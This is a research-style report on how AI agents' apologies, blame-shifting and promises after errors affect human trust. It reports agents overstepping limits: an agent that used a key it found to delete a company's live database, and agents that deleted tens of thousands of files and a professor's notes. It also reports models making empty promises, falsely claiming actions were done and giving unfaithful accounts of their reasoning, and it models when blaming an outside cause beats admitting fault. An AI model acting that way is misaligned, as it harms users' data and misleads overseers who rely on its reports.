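| *AI & Society* study, from OwnYourAI | The tool doesn't yet support some features | The information fed into it lacked similar images | Outside, in the objective task |
| Chen and colleagues | It retrieved inaccurate information | The user gave too little information | Inside in a plain chat window, no clear difference for a human-like doctor |
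| Zhang and colleagues | The robot itself | An external cause | Neither |
| Bai and Chen, from Webb and colleagues | Lack of ability or integrity | External factors | Outside |

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies label causes. The AI doctor's "internal" cause was inaccurate information that it had retrieved. This closely resembles the "external" cause in the *AI & Society* study, which was inadequate information that someone had fed into the AI. In both studies, people responded better when the agent blamed its information than when it gave the other explanation.

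The alternatives also differed in whom they accused. Blaming the user adds an accusation to the original error, while blaming a dataset or a website accuses nobody in the conversation. An assistant that says "you didn't give me your time zone" may be right, but it is telling a traveller who has just lost a night's booking that the loss was their own fault. Many participants also didn't accept the AI doctor's accusation. Those who had heard it blame the user were asked whether the AI's inaccurate information had caused the failure, and their answers averaged 3.54 on a seven-point scale, not far below the midpoint.

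In a small online study, *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, 37 people rated AI agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent, more likeable and better at recovering from errors than agents that shifted the blame to others. The better-rated agents also sounded more sincere, so accepting the blame may not explain all of the difference.

Three of the five experiments in the table, which used different agents and tasks, found that blaming an external cause worked better than self-blame in at least some conditions. This is fairly good evidence that the rule that people should take full blame for incompetence doesn't always hold for machines. Only Kim and Song's study supports the claim that the agent's human-likeness decides which apology works, and the evidence from the AI doctor points the other way. A better test would keep the agent and the error the same and vary only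 whom or what the agent blames: itself, its data, another company or the user.

### Social rules, or a machine that can't change

There are two main explanations for why machines might sometimes follow the human rule and sometimes reverse it. One, which researchers call the Computers Are Social Actors paradigm, is that people apply social rules to machines. It predicts that an agent that seems human should do best by taking responsibility, while one that seems like a tool gains less from being polite.

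The other explanation is that people think a machine's abilities are fixed. They expect an accountant who admits ignorance to learn, but they take a machine's admission of a weakness only as evidence that the weakness exists. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose the traveller thinks the wrong date had either a lasting cause, which would make 30% of future bookings wrong, or a temporary one, which would make 2% wrong. Each kind of reply changes how likely the lasting cause seems.

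| What the traveller hears and believes | Chance that the cause is lasting | Expected share of wrong bookings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 16% |
| The assistant admits a weakness, and the traveller thinks it can improve | 20% | About 8% |
| The assistant admits a weakness, and the traveller thinks it can't improve | 90% | About 27% |
| The assistant blames an outside cause, and the traveller believes it | 10% | About 5% |

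If the traveller doesn't believe the outside cause, the expected share stays at 16%. With these figures, if the assistant can improve, the excuse beats an admission only when the traveller thinks the excuse is at least 75% likely to be true. If the assistant can't improve, the excuse beats an admission even when the traveller doesn't believe it, because 16% is lower than 27%. The calculation leaves out the damage that an unconvincing excuse does to the assistant's perceived honesty.

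The same reasoning explains why blaming her managers helped the accountant. People regard her dishonesty as lasting, so even a doubtful excuse helps. If this reasoning is right, people treat incompetence in a machine much as they treat dishonesty in a person.

*I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023), a follow-up from the same university as the investment game, tested the idea directly. In the experiment, 150 people made 40 investment decisions with an agent's recommendations. It varied whether people saw AI's ability as able to grow or fixed, and whether the agent blamed itself or an outside cause when it apologised. Trust fell less when people thought AI could improve. It recovered most when people thought AI's ability was fixed and the agent blamed an outside cause.

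People who thought the AI was fixed had lost more trust and so had more to regain, but this can't fully explain the result, because those who heard the AI blame itself had at least as much to regain and recovered less of it. The result fits the second explanation well, but it comes from a single study averaging fewer than 40 people per group.

The first explanation gets some support from Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*. They recruited 400 Americans to work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot picked ten boxes and the participant checked each serial number against a screen. The robot picked the wrong box three times. In three of the five groups, it responded to each error with the same sentence:

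- The apology was "I'm sorry I got the wrong box that time."
- The denial was "I picked the correct box that time so something else must have gone wrong."
- The promise was "I'll do better next time and get the right box."

In a fourth group, the robot made the same errors and said nothing, and in a fifth it made no errors. Before the task, participants had rated the robot's capacity for conscious experience (feeling emotions, pain or hunger) and for intentional agency (planning, learning and controlling itself).

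Apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could feel. For each extra point of perceived conscious experience, the change in trust from before the error to after the apology was 0.44 points more favorable. When the robot stayed silent, the figure was 0.15 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The benefit of an apology over silence would therefore be about 0.6 points greater for someone who rated the robot's conscious experience two points higher than another person did.

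Esterwood and Robert draw the same conclusion about denials, for which the figure was 0.32. That was not significantly higher than the figure for silence, so the evidence is much stronger for apologies than for denials. People who see feelings in a robot might simply be kinder to it whatever it does. For promises the figure was about zero.

Perceived agency made no significant difference to any of the reactions. This is slight evidence against the idea that people reject a machine's apology because they think it can't change. The agency scale included the capacity to learn, so if that idea were right, promises should have worked better on people who thought the robot could learn and control itself. But the scale also covered planning and reasoning, and someone can believe a robot plans and reasons without expecting it to get better at picking boxes.

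The researchers measured people's beliefs about the robot's mind but didn't manipulate them, so the beliefs may not have caused the difference. People who readily see feelings in a robot may also respond more warmly to politeness in general, and the analysis controlled for how trusting people were but not for this warmth. The robot also never blamed something else when it apologised, so the experiment can't explain the reversal that Kim and Song found. The claim that an apology's effect depends on people seeing feelings in a machine therefore rests on one correlational result.

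The two explanations can both be true. People who see the assistant as like a person may care whether it is sorry, while people who see it as a tool may care only whether it will work in the future. Evidence that the tool has changed should matter more to the second group than either kind of apology. If so, the advantage of blaming the input would also shrink as people get used to AI agents that improve with each version, but none of these experiments followed people's beliefs over time.

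### Errors and choices

An agent can blame itself for a failure or for a decision, and people respond very differently to the two. In the military-mission experiment by Kox and colleagues, the agent either said "I failed to advise you correctly" and blamed a sensor too weak to detect the explosive, or said it had chosen the quickest route because the team was losing time.

The table gives the recovered share for each belief, calculated from the average ratings.

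| Belief about the partner | After explaining an error | After explaining a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Benevolence | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Integrity | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Belief in the partner's goodwill returned to its original level when the partner explained the failure as an error, but fell further when it explained the failure as a choice. The partner didn't stay silent in any group, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two explanations, since both groups had the same time to recover. Participants also liked the partner less after the choice explanation, although they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

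The choice had a sensible purpose, so the result is more relevant to real agents than results from experiments with greedy robots. Kox and colleagues argue that robots will increasingly have to make trade-offs, such as between a fast route and a safe one, and that these decisions can hurt someone even when the robot isn't selfish. A booking assistant may choose a cheap non-refundable room over a more expensive flexible one because its instructions put price first. If the traveller then has to cancel, the assistant's explanation will show that it worked as designed and would do the same again.

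The recovery of perceived ability after the error is harder to explain. A sensor that was too weak for one explosive will probably be too weak for the next, so the explanation should have made people expect more failures. Kox and colleagues had expected it to hinder the recovery. Participants' comments may explain why it didn't. Some blamed the sensor rather than the partner, whether the partner was a robot or a human. One wrote of the robot that "it bases its decisions on what its sensors detect".

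So an agent can take responsibility in its apology and still name a cause that people regard as partly external. It is natural to distinguish a human scout from the scout's faulty device, but a robot's sensor is part of the robot. The boundary is even less clear for an AI agent, because its model, its data and the websites it uses may all come from different companies. A traveller may forgive the assistant for a bad tool if they think of it as a character with tools, but may not care which part failed if they think of it as a product.

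Kox and colleagues also expected people to judge human and robotic partners differently, because earlier research suggested that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. They found no difference, but only 22 students had each type of partner. With groups that small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Both partners were virtual characters that participants could hear but not answer, and on a five-point scale of human-likeness, the human averaged only 2.7 and the robot 2.2. The experiment is therefore very weak evidence that people treat humans and machines alike, though it is good evidence that choices are harder to repair than errors, at least for these participants.

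### What a human-like manner gains and costs

Designers often give agents a name, a face or a friendly voice, partly in the hope that people will be more patient with them. Giving machines human-like features is called anthropomorphism, as is people's habit of seeing human traits in them. Several studies cited by Kox and colleagues found that trust fell more steeply after errors by machine-like agents than after errors by humans or human-like agents. De Visser and colleagues (2016) found something similar, which Chen and colleagues summarise as greater "trust resilience" towards human-like agents. How human-like a robot looks may also affect which response to an error works best, according to the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* (2021), which describes a comparison of apologies, denials, explanations and promises.

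Appearing human-like seems to help the AI doctor too. After the apology, trust was 4.03 for the human-like doctor and 3.72 for the plain chat window. Nearly all of this gain came when the AI offered sympathy ("Dear friend, I truly understand your concern"), where trust was 4.26 for the human-like doctor and 3.72 for the plain window. When the AI offered detailed dosage advice, its appearance made almost no difference.

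Sympathy also made it safer to blame the user. When the AI blamed the user, trust averaged 3.99 if it was sympathetic and 3.54 if it gave information. When it blamed itself, trust was about the same with either. Trust recovered most, to 4.38, with a human-like doctor that blamed the user sympathetically. It recovered least, to 3.36, with a plain chatbot that blamed the user and gave dosage advice. Average trust had fallen from 5.35 at the start to 3.19 after the error, so the doctor regained about 55% of the lost trust and the chatbot about 8%. Each of these groups had only about 65 people, so the ranking of individual combinations could easily change in another sample.

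But this experiment can't show that a human-like appearance makes people more tolerant of error. Everyone saw the mistake in plain text, and the human-like doctor appeared only with the apology, so nobody rated the doctor before the mistake. People may have trusted a picture of a doctor more than a chat window even without an error.

A human-like manner also raises expectations. *When customers know it's AI*, a study of customer service, describes how the more human an AI sounds, the more customers hold it to human standards. This happens especially when emotions run high, because customers then judge whether the other party cares rather than whether the process worked. Later discovering that a moving apology came from an AI can itself violate their trust.

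The risk is therefore greatest with angry customers, to whom companies are most likely to want to offer a warm apology. An agent that has been open about being a machine from the start has less to reveal. It also has less to gain from sounding sorry if apologies work mainly on people who attribute feelings to it.

Some of the interest in human-like design comes from research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it performs better than a human. The greater fall in reliance on the AI adviser in the *AI & Society* study is an example, and it occurred even though the AI had apologised. The term also often refers to a general preference for human advice, which people may have before they see any error. Evidence on this preference is mixed. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a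 meta-analysis that tried to explain the mixed results by separating people who only evaluate advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong "human superiority effect" in decisions.

The usual explanation for how people react to errors is that they expect machines to be perfect and humans to be fallible, so a machine's mistake disappoints them more. Kox and colleagues cite newer studies that don't fit this explanation. In some, people at first overestimated the human's reliability rather than the machine's, and in others they trusted both equally.

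In the *AI & Society* study, reliance on the human expert fell about three quarters as much as reliance on the AI. Most of the loss would therefore have occurred whoever had given the bad advice, and making an AI seem more human could recover at most about a quarter of it.

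## Repeated errors, broken promises and cheap apologies

Someone who works with an AI assistant all day may hear it apologise 20 times, yet most experiments on trust repair test only one error or a few. The 20th apology may not work as well as the first. An apology's effect depends on what people infer from it about the agent, and that depends on how readily agents apologise.

### When an apology is informative

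An apology is evidence of future improvement only if agents that will improve are more likely to apologise than agents that won't. Suppose that half of all booking assistants will soon stop getting dates wrong and the other half never will. A traveller whose assistant has just booked the wrong night can't tell which kind it is. If every assistant apologises after every error, both kinds are equally likely to apologise, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The traveller should still be 50% sure that the assistant will improve after hearing the apology, however sincere it sounds.

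Now suppose that assistants with a fix can announce it. If no other assistant ever announces one, an announcement proves that the assistant will improve. More realistically, perhaps 60% of the improving assistants announce a fix and 5% of the others falsely claim one. The ratio is then 12 to 1, and an announcement makes the traveller 92% sure that the assistant will improve. But an apology without an announcement now lowers the figure from 50% to 30%. Weighted by how often each happens, the two figures still average 50%. Announcements therefore don't raise trust in assistants overall, but they help people trust the ones that will improve. If false claims became as common as true ones, the ratio would return to 1 and an announcement would no longer change the traveller's estimate.

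Software can produce a false claim as easily as a true one, so it matters whether apologising costs anything. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, model a customer who has had bad service and doesn't know whether to blame the firm or bad luck. If apologies are free, good and bad firms both apologise and the customer learns nothing. A costly apology can distinguish good firms from bad ones if good firms gain more by making it, for instance because their customers stay longer once they know how good the service is.

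Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises & Partnership*, found that making a promise, even a free one, led people to behave more reliably. Their evidence fits the idea that people live up to others' expectations to avoid feeling guilty. An AI agent may have no such motive, although its developers could still design it to keep its word. People can also devalue their own apologies by overusing them. Szanton and colleagues cite research in which each apology seemed less valuable where apologies were common.

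An admission of error can become uninformative in the same way, if an assistant agrees that it made a mistake whether or not it did. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) examined four-turn conversations in which users tried to correct language models. Some models resisted almost every correction, even appropriate ones, while others gave in easily even when the correction was wrong.

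### Three promises in a trust game

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) provides the clearest human evidence on promises. In its experiment, 262 people played seven rounds of a game with an unseen partner. Each round, a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back.

The researchers controlled the partner, who kept everything in the first two rounds and returned $9 in every later round. Players learned what the partner had decided each round, even if they had kept their own money. Before the third round, some players got a handwritten promise that the partner would always return $9, some got an apology ("I really screwed up"), some got both and some got neither. Half of the players had also received notes before the first two rounds in which the partner promised to return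 $12, but the partner never did.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each message changed the chance that players would pass the money, compared with players who received no messages. The figures come from the researchers' statistical model, which also projects the long-run effect.

| Message | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
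| Promise before round 3 | +13 | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Apology before round 3 | −10 | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| False promises before rounds 1 and 2 | +35 | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |

The promise restored trust sooner, but after a few fair rounds trust in the silent partner had recovered almost as much. At the end, players still rated a partner who had kept the promise higher on a seven-point scale of trust, integrity, honesty and reliability (4.77, against 3.48 for the silent partner).

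The false promises led more players to pass their money in round 2, but they did lasting damage. The deceived players were then much slower to trust the partner again, and a new promise before round 3 raised their chance of passing by only about 7 points, instead of 58. The partner's actions were identical in every group, so worse behavior by the partner can't explain the damage. Losing money may explain some of it, though, because more of the deceived players had passed their $6 and lost it.

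Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that the apology had no effect, which may be too strong. The groups that got only an apology took part later than the others, and the table shows their trust was already 10 points lower before they read the apology. Measured from round 2, their trust rose about 16 points more than the silent group's. By the same reasoning, the promise probably raised trust by closer to 45 points than 58.

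### Late rides and $5 coupons

Halperin and colleagues tested their model on 1.5 million Uber riders in six large American markets. In an earlier analysis, they had found that riders who arrived very late later spent 5–10% less with Uber than similar riders who arrived on time. In 2017, they emailed people an hour after a late ride, usually one that took at least 10 to 15 minutes longer than Uber had estimated. The email contained an apology (in one of three versions), a $5 coupon, both or neither. The researchers then tracked spending for 84 days.

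In the first week, riders who got only the coupon spent about 1.5% more than riders who got nothing, even after subtracting the value of the coupons they used. A basic apology with a coupon had the same effect. Without a coupon, the basic apology raised spending by 0.7%, which was not statistically significant. By day 84, riders who got an apology without a coupon were spending slightly less than those who got nothing. The difference was largest, at about 1.4%, when Uber said in the apology that it was working hard to improve its arrival times.

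The researchers conclude that "money speaks louder than words", but the simple averages support this less clearly. In the week after a late ride, riders spent an average of $45.42 if they got nothing, $45.74 if they got only a coupon and $45.75 if they got only an apology. The coupon's lead in spending appears in an analysis that adjusts for differences between riders and gives less weight to the heaviest spenders. In the simple averages, coupon recipients did take slightly more trips.

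The emails were also weak apologies. None of the published wording includes "sorry", and only one version accepted that the delay was Uber's fault. Only about 30% of people opened the emails, so the effects on those who read them could have been around three times as large as the measured effects.

Halperin and colleagues also discuss other studies, which had mixed results. At Via, another ride company, a $5 coupon after a bad ride raised spending, but an apology alone had no effect. On an auction website, apologies worked better than money at persuading customers to change a bad rating. Changing a rating is free, whereas another ride costs money, so an apology may persuade customers to forgive a company but not to keep using it. The auction seller also offered the money in return for a better rating, which may have looked like a bribe.

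To test repeated apologies, the researchers sent some riders a second apology after a second late ride, and a third after a third. These apologies used the version that implied a promise to do better. With a coupon, the first apology raised spending by about 2%, and the second made no significant difference. The third significantly reduced spending, compared with riders who had three late rides but received only two apologies. Riders also took fewer trips after the third apology, so the cost of the coupon can't explain the result.

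Halperin and colleagues suggest that each apology acted as a promise, which Uber broke with the next late ride. But the apologies without coupons contained the same promise, and repeating those had no significant effect. Perhaps more people opened an email that offered $5 in its subject line, or a third coupon may have made late rides look routine. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because no group received repeated apologies that made no promise.

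A company that offers an AI agent could imitate the coupon by refunding its fee whenever the agent makes a mistake. Unlike an automatic apology, this policy costs the company more when the agent errs more often, so it gives the company a reason to reduce errors, and offering it is some evidence that the agent is reliable.

### Three wrong boxes

Research on robots tests repeated errors more directly. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) used a version of their box-checking task in a virtual warehouse. The robot made three errors and responded with an apology, a denial, a promise or an explanation. The study had 240 participants, according to Wadley's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*.

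After the three errors, no reaction had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Denials did worst throughout, while apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well. Those three reactions restored belief in the robot's benevolence but not in its ability or integrity.

Esterwood (2023) acknowledges in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* that the researchers measured trustworthiness only once, at the end. The same reactions might have failed to restore it fully after a single error, so the design can't show that they became less effective as errors accumulated. It therefore can't support Robert's statement to Wadley that the results support the adage "three strikes and you're out", or the summary in *WSM-Aware HRI* that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trustworthiness as violations accumulate.

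People's ratings of the robot's ability should not have recovered fully, because a robot that gets three boxes in ten wrong is less able than they probably assumed at the start. Their ratings of its integrity also stayed lower, which is harder to explain because picking the wrong box isn't dishonest. People may have thought it dishonest to apologise and then repeat the error, or they may have rated an unreliable robot lower on everything.

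An earlier warehouse experiment by Esterwood and Robert measured trust before and after each error, so it is a better test of the "three strikes" idea. It had 100 participants, divided equally between the four reactions and silence. The robot got the third, sixth and ninth boxes wrong.

After each error by the silent robot, trust fell about one point more than it did with a robot that made no errors (1.08, 0.93 and 1.00 points). The third error reduced trust no more than the first, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people reach a limit at the third error.

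The robot's reaction made no significant difference to the fall in trust after any of the three errors. It accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in those falls after the first error, 5% after the second and 2% after the third. This decline would fit the robot's words having less effect with each error, but with 20 people in each group it could easily be chance. The analysis also treated any rise in trust as no change, so it couldn't detect a reaction that left people trusting the robot more than before the error.

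In a combined test, the effects of the reactions varied from one error to the next. The clearest result came after the second error, when a promise limited the fall in trust among people who liked the idea of working with robots, but may have been the worst of all the reactions for people who didn't. By the third error, this difference had disappeared.

People can regain some trust in a robot after it apologises, even if it has failed before. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, 30 people saw a four-legged robot fail at delivering bricks and at counting them. After each failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task. Because the tasks differed and no robot stayed silent for comparison, we can't tell from these figures how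 much either apology contributed.

### Promises that an agent can't keep

In *Robot Broken Promise?*, an online study by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), a robot repeatedly failed by giving people verbal and non-verbal information that didn't match. It either made a general apology or added something to it, such as a warning or a promise. Trust fell significantly when the robot broke a promise, compared with when it made only a general apology.

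This seems to conflict with the *Three Strikes* result, where promises did no worse than apologies. The wording of the promise may explain the difference. In the 100-person warehouse experiment, the robot promised to get the right box next time, and it got the next two right. People may have thought it had kept its promise, even though it made another error later. If the errors in the 240-person experiment were spaced the same way, the robot's promises there were not clearly broken either.

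The trust game suggests that promises can be very effective, but its players were judging what their partner would choose to do. A partner who has been keeping all the money can start sharing it at once, whereas a robot that misreads serial numbers can't simply decide to read them correctly. Promises should therefore be more convincing about choices than about abilities, and most errors by AI agents look like failures of ability. In the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, an AI's promise to do better was no more effective than silence, even though its answers then improved.

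AI agents also make promises they have no means of keeping. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could carry it out. For example, a chatbot may say "I'll remember next time" when it has no memory between conversations. Such a promise differs from a broken one because it was impossible to keep from the start.

In one study, researchers gave language models 293 requests for future actions, such as sending a reminder or remembering a shellfish allergy. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely claimed that the action was done in 45.9% of their responses. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol, a more advanced model, was 4.4%. Telling the small models what they couldn't do cut their failures nearly in half.

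These rates don't measure how often chatbots make empty promises in everyday use. Tang and colleagues found no suitable requests in the public chatbot logs they searched, and they wrote more than half of the requests they used from templates. None of the requests was a complaint about an error. But the same limits apply to an assistant that books the wrong night and then promises to remember the traveller's time zone. If it has no lasting memory, the traveller will have to correct the same error on the next trip and may also resent the false promise.

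An assistant with a memory can save the time zone before it promises anything. But every model that Tang and colleagues tested sometimes made a promise and then failed to use the tool it had for keeping it. A saved setting that the traveller can inspect is better evidence of a change than a promise, because an assistant that has changed nothing can't show one.

### Why later apologies may do less

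Trust could keep falling despite repeated apologies because the apologies become less convincing, because the errors add up as evidence that the agent is unreliable, or because people treat each broken promise as a further violation. These explanations are easy to confuse because all three predict that people will trust an agent less after its third apology than after its first.

Another invented example shows how much the errors alone could explain. Suppose a traveller starts out 90% sure that an assistant is reliable. Reliable assistants get 5% of bookings wrong and unreliable ones 25%, so each error cuts the odds that this one is reliable to a fifth. Reliable assistants are also twice as likely as unreliable ones to give an informative apology after an error, so each such apology doubles the odds. The table shows the traveller's confidence after each error and apology, ignoring any correct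 bookings in between.

| What the apologies tell the traveller | After one error | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because every assistant apologises | 64% | 26% | 7% |
| Something the first time, and nothing after that | 78% | 42% | 13% |
| Something new each time | 78% | 59% | 37% |

A traveller who gives up when confidence drops below 50% leaves after the second error in the first two cases and after the third in the last. With these numbers, apologising raises tolerance by one error, but only if every apology contains new information for the traveller, which is unlikely when an assistant apologises automatically.

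In the first row, confidence falls sharply even though the third apology is as uninformative as the first. So a fall in trust over several apologies doesn't show that the apologies have become less effective. To test that, researchers would have to compare the apologising agent with a silent one after each error. Esterwood and Robert did this with 100 participants, but the result was inconclusive.

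The case that errors add up is stronger, partly because we would expect them to if people learn from experience. Some people also say they are waiting for more evidence. When Ashktorab and colleagues asked about a chatbot that had invented a citation, people said in about 20% of responses that their trust would depend on how it performed in future, compared with 12% for a wrong reservation time.

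There is also good evidence that a broken promise does harm of its own. In the trust game, players saw the same selfish behaviour with or without false promises, and the false promises did lasting damage. Nesset and colleagues found similar harm with a robot. But the trust game involved deliberate deception, and people may be more forgiving of an assistant that seems to have sincerely tried.

A study could distinguish between these explanations by giving everyone the same series of errors and varying only what the agent says. If apologies lose their effect when repeated, an agent that apologises only for its third error should be trusted more after that error than one that has apologised for all three. If people treat broken promises as violations, an agent that keeps promising to improve should end up less trusted than one that apologises without promising. If only the errors matter, trust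 should fall by the same amount whatever the agent says.

The content of an apology may matter more over a long session than after a single error. Suppose an assistant makes a wrong booking for a traveller and blames a misread time zone. If the next wrong booking has a different cause, the explanation may still be true, but if the cause is the same, the traveller learns that the assistant recognised the fault and didn't fix it. A vague apology avoids that risk but gives the traveller no reason to expect fewer errors.

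An apology should also have less effect on people who have used an agent for a long time. In the model by Halperin and colleagues, apologies work best on customers who are still unsure about a firm, because regular customers already know how good it is. Their data from Uber only weakly supported this. If the same holds for AI agents, an apology should help most in the first few days of use, when people are still deciding whether to keep an agent.

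Some people put a lot of work into an agent before giving up on it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes users of AI companions that can act on their own. One woman felt hurt when her companion failed to remember her, although she knew the cause was technical. She told it so and discussed with it how to change its design to prevent this from happening again. She generally felt that trust could be restored. Other users ran out of patience after repeated problems. One suspected that changes to the underlying model had altered her companion, and had already tried "fixing the code, fixing bugs, and changing my expectations".

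## What deployed agents say after mistakes, and whether it is true

In most experiments so far, researchers arranged the error, so they knew its cause, and they wrote the agent's reply. AI agents in everyday use write their own replies, which are often the only account people have of what went wrong. In several cases covered by the press in 2026, an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, deleted files that its user needed.

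### The wiped company database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and customers. A coding agent deleted its live database on 24 April 2026, the date given in AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched login credential. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, looked for a key that would let it do so, and found one in an unrelated file.

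The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume, and at first the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied with a list of its failures, including "I guessed instead of verifying". It also wrote "you never asked me to delete anything" and "I violated every principle I was given".

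*An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) calls the text that Crane published an apology. The text accepts responsibility and explains the error but expresses no regret, so this report treats it as an admission with an explanation rather than an apology. Mallett also wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, the coding tool involved. The US company Anysphere makes Cursor, as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports. Anthropic made the model that Cursor was running, Claude Opus 4.6, and a third company, Railway, hosted the data.

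Crane used the admission as evidence, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing." It did not placate him, and he directed most of his anger at the companies. He accused Cursor of advertising safeguards that didn't work, and Railway of letting a single command destroy a volume without confirmation.

Railway recovered the data within days. Before that, Crane had written that he was "appalled" by Railway's response and that readers might want to reconsider using it. Afterwards he wrote that he had "always LOVED" its service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). One customer's reaction is weak evidence, but his tone changed after the data was recovered, and the agent's detailed confession had produced no similar change.

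Many onlookers blamed Crane. Some said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Information Age reports that he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". In PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, he admits one mistake, keeping a key to the live system on a company computer. But he compares the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver paid for but that turn out not to exist.

Posters on the FreeBSD forums disagreed about the word "confession" in a thread also titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. One argued that a model that predicts text can no more confess than a deck of tarot cards can. Another answered that the word was accurate enough for a program that, when asked, listed the rules it had broken.

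### The 48,000 files and the lecture notes

The September case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. A developer had asked it to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of his project where the agent could test corrections without touching the original. Ten earlier jobs had gone well, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026). This time the agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror and wrote a new one to clear out the old copy.

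Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains that the old copy contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the working project. The script followed them and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old copy. The developer concluded that the other 48,218 were live project files, all deleted in 103 seconds. The script also damaged the project's history in Git, the system that tracks versions of the code, and the developer admitted that he had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

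The agent then addressed the developer by name, told him to stop and read, and said "I broke something". Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that the agent apologised, though the words quoted in the coverage again contain no "sorry". Unlike the agent at PocketOS, this one seems to have reported the damage without being asked. An unprompted report gives the user a chance to limit the harm, but here the script had already finished.

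In a Reddit post since deleted, the developer wrote "This can't be real", according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The post drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. InternetUA reports that a bot summarising the replies wrote that people had found the agent's frankness funny and that the developer had neglected basic practice.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted a year of constitutional law lecture notes and his whole current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes Claude's reply: "You're right to be angry. I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story publicly as a warning about using AI for mundane tasks.

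The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes a shorter reply, "Sorry, typo", which the agent wrote after wiping a developer's home directory. It is the only one of the four replies whose quoted words include "sorry", though it seems unlikely to console anyone.

None of these cases shows that an agent's words changed how anyone felt or what they did next. There was no comparison with an agent that made the same error and stayed silent, and nobody measured the owners' trust before and after. The cases are also a skewed sample, because vivid confessions attract news coverage and similar errors by silent agents may have gone unreported.

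The blame that fell on users is particularly easy to read too much into. People may go easier on an agent that has already admitted fault and look for somebody else to criticise, but the developer had no current backup, and programmers would probably have pointed that out whatever the agent said.

### Why a confession can be wrong

Crane treated the agent's statement as testimony about what had gone wrong. Parts of it can bear that weight better than others.

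| What the PocketOS agent said | What could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | The conversation |
| It had not read Railway's documentation before acting | The log of its actions |
| It had broken a rule against destructive commands | The wording of the rule, which as quoted covered only Git commands, and this was not one |
| It had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment | Only reasoning that it wrote down before the deletion, and even that might be incomplete |

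The last row answers Crane's question and is the hardest to check. A language model writes its explanation after the event, producing text that fits the conversation so far. It can read back its earlier commands and messages, but not the internal calculations that led to them. The conversation also suggests what a good answer would look like. The PocketOS agent opened its reply by quoting an instruction never to guess, then said that it had guessed. That may be true, but a different model that played no part in the deletion could have written much the same thing after reading the same conversation.

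Experiments on simpler tasks show that a model's account of its reasoning often omits what changed its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The models wrote this reasoning before they answered, so an account written afterwards may be even less reliable.

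*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and compared this with the model's own explanation. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, a correct method taught in schools but not the one it had used.

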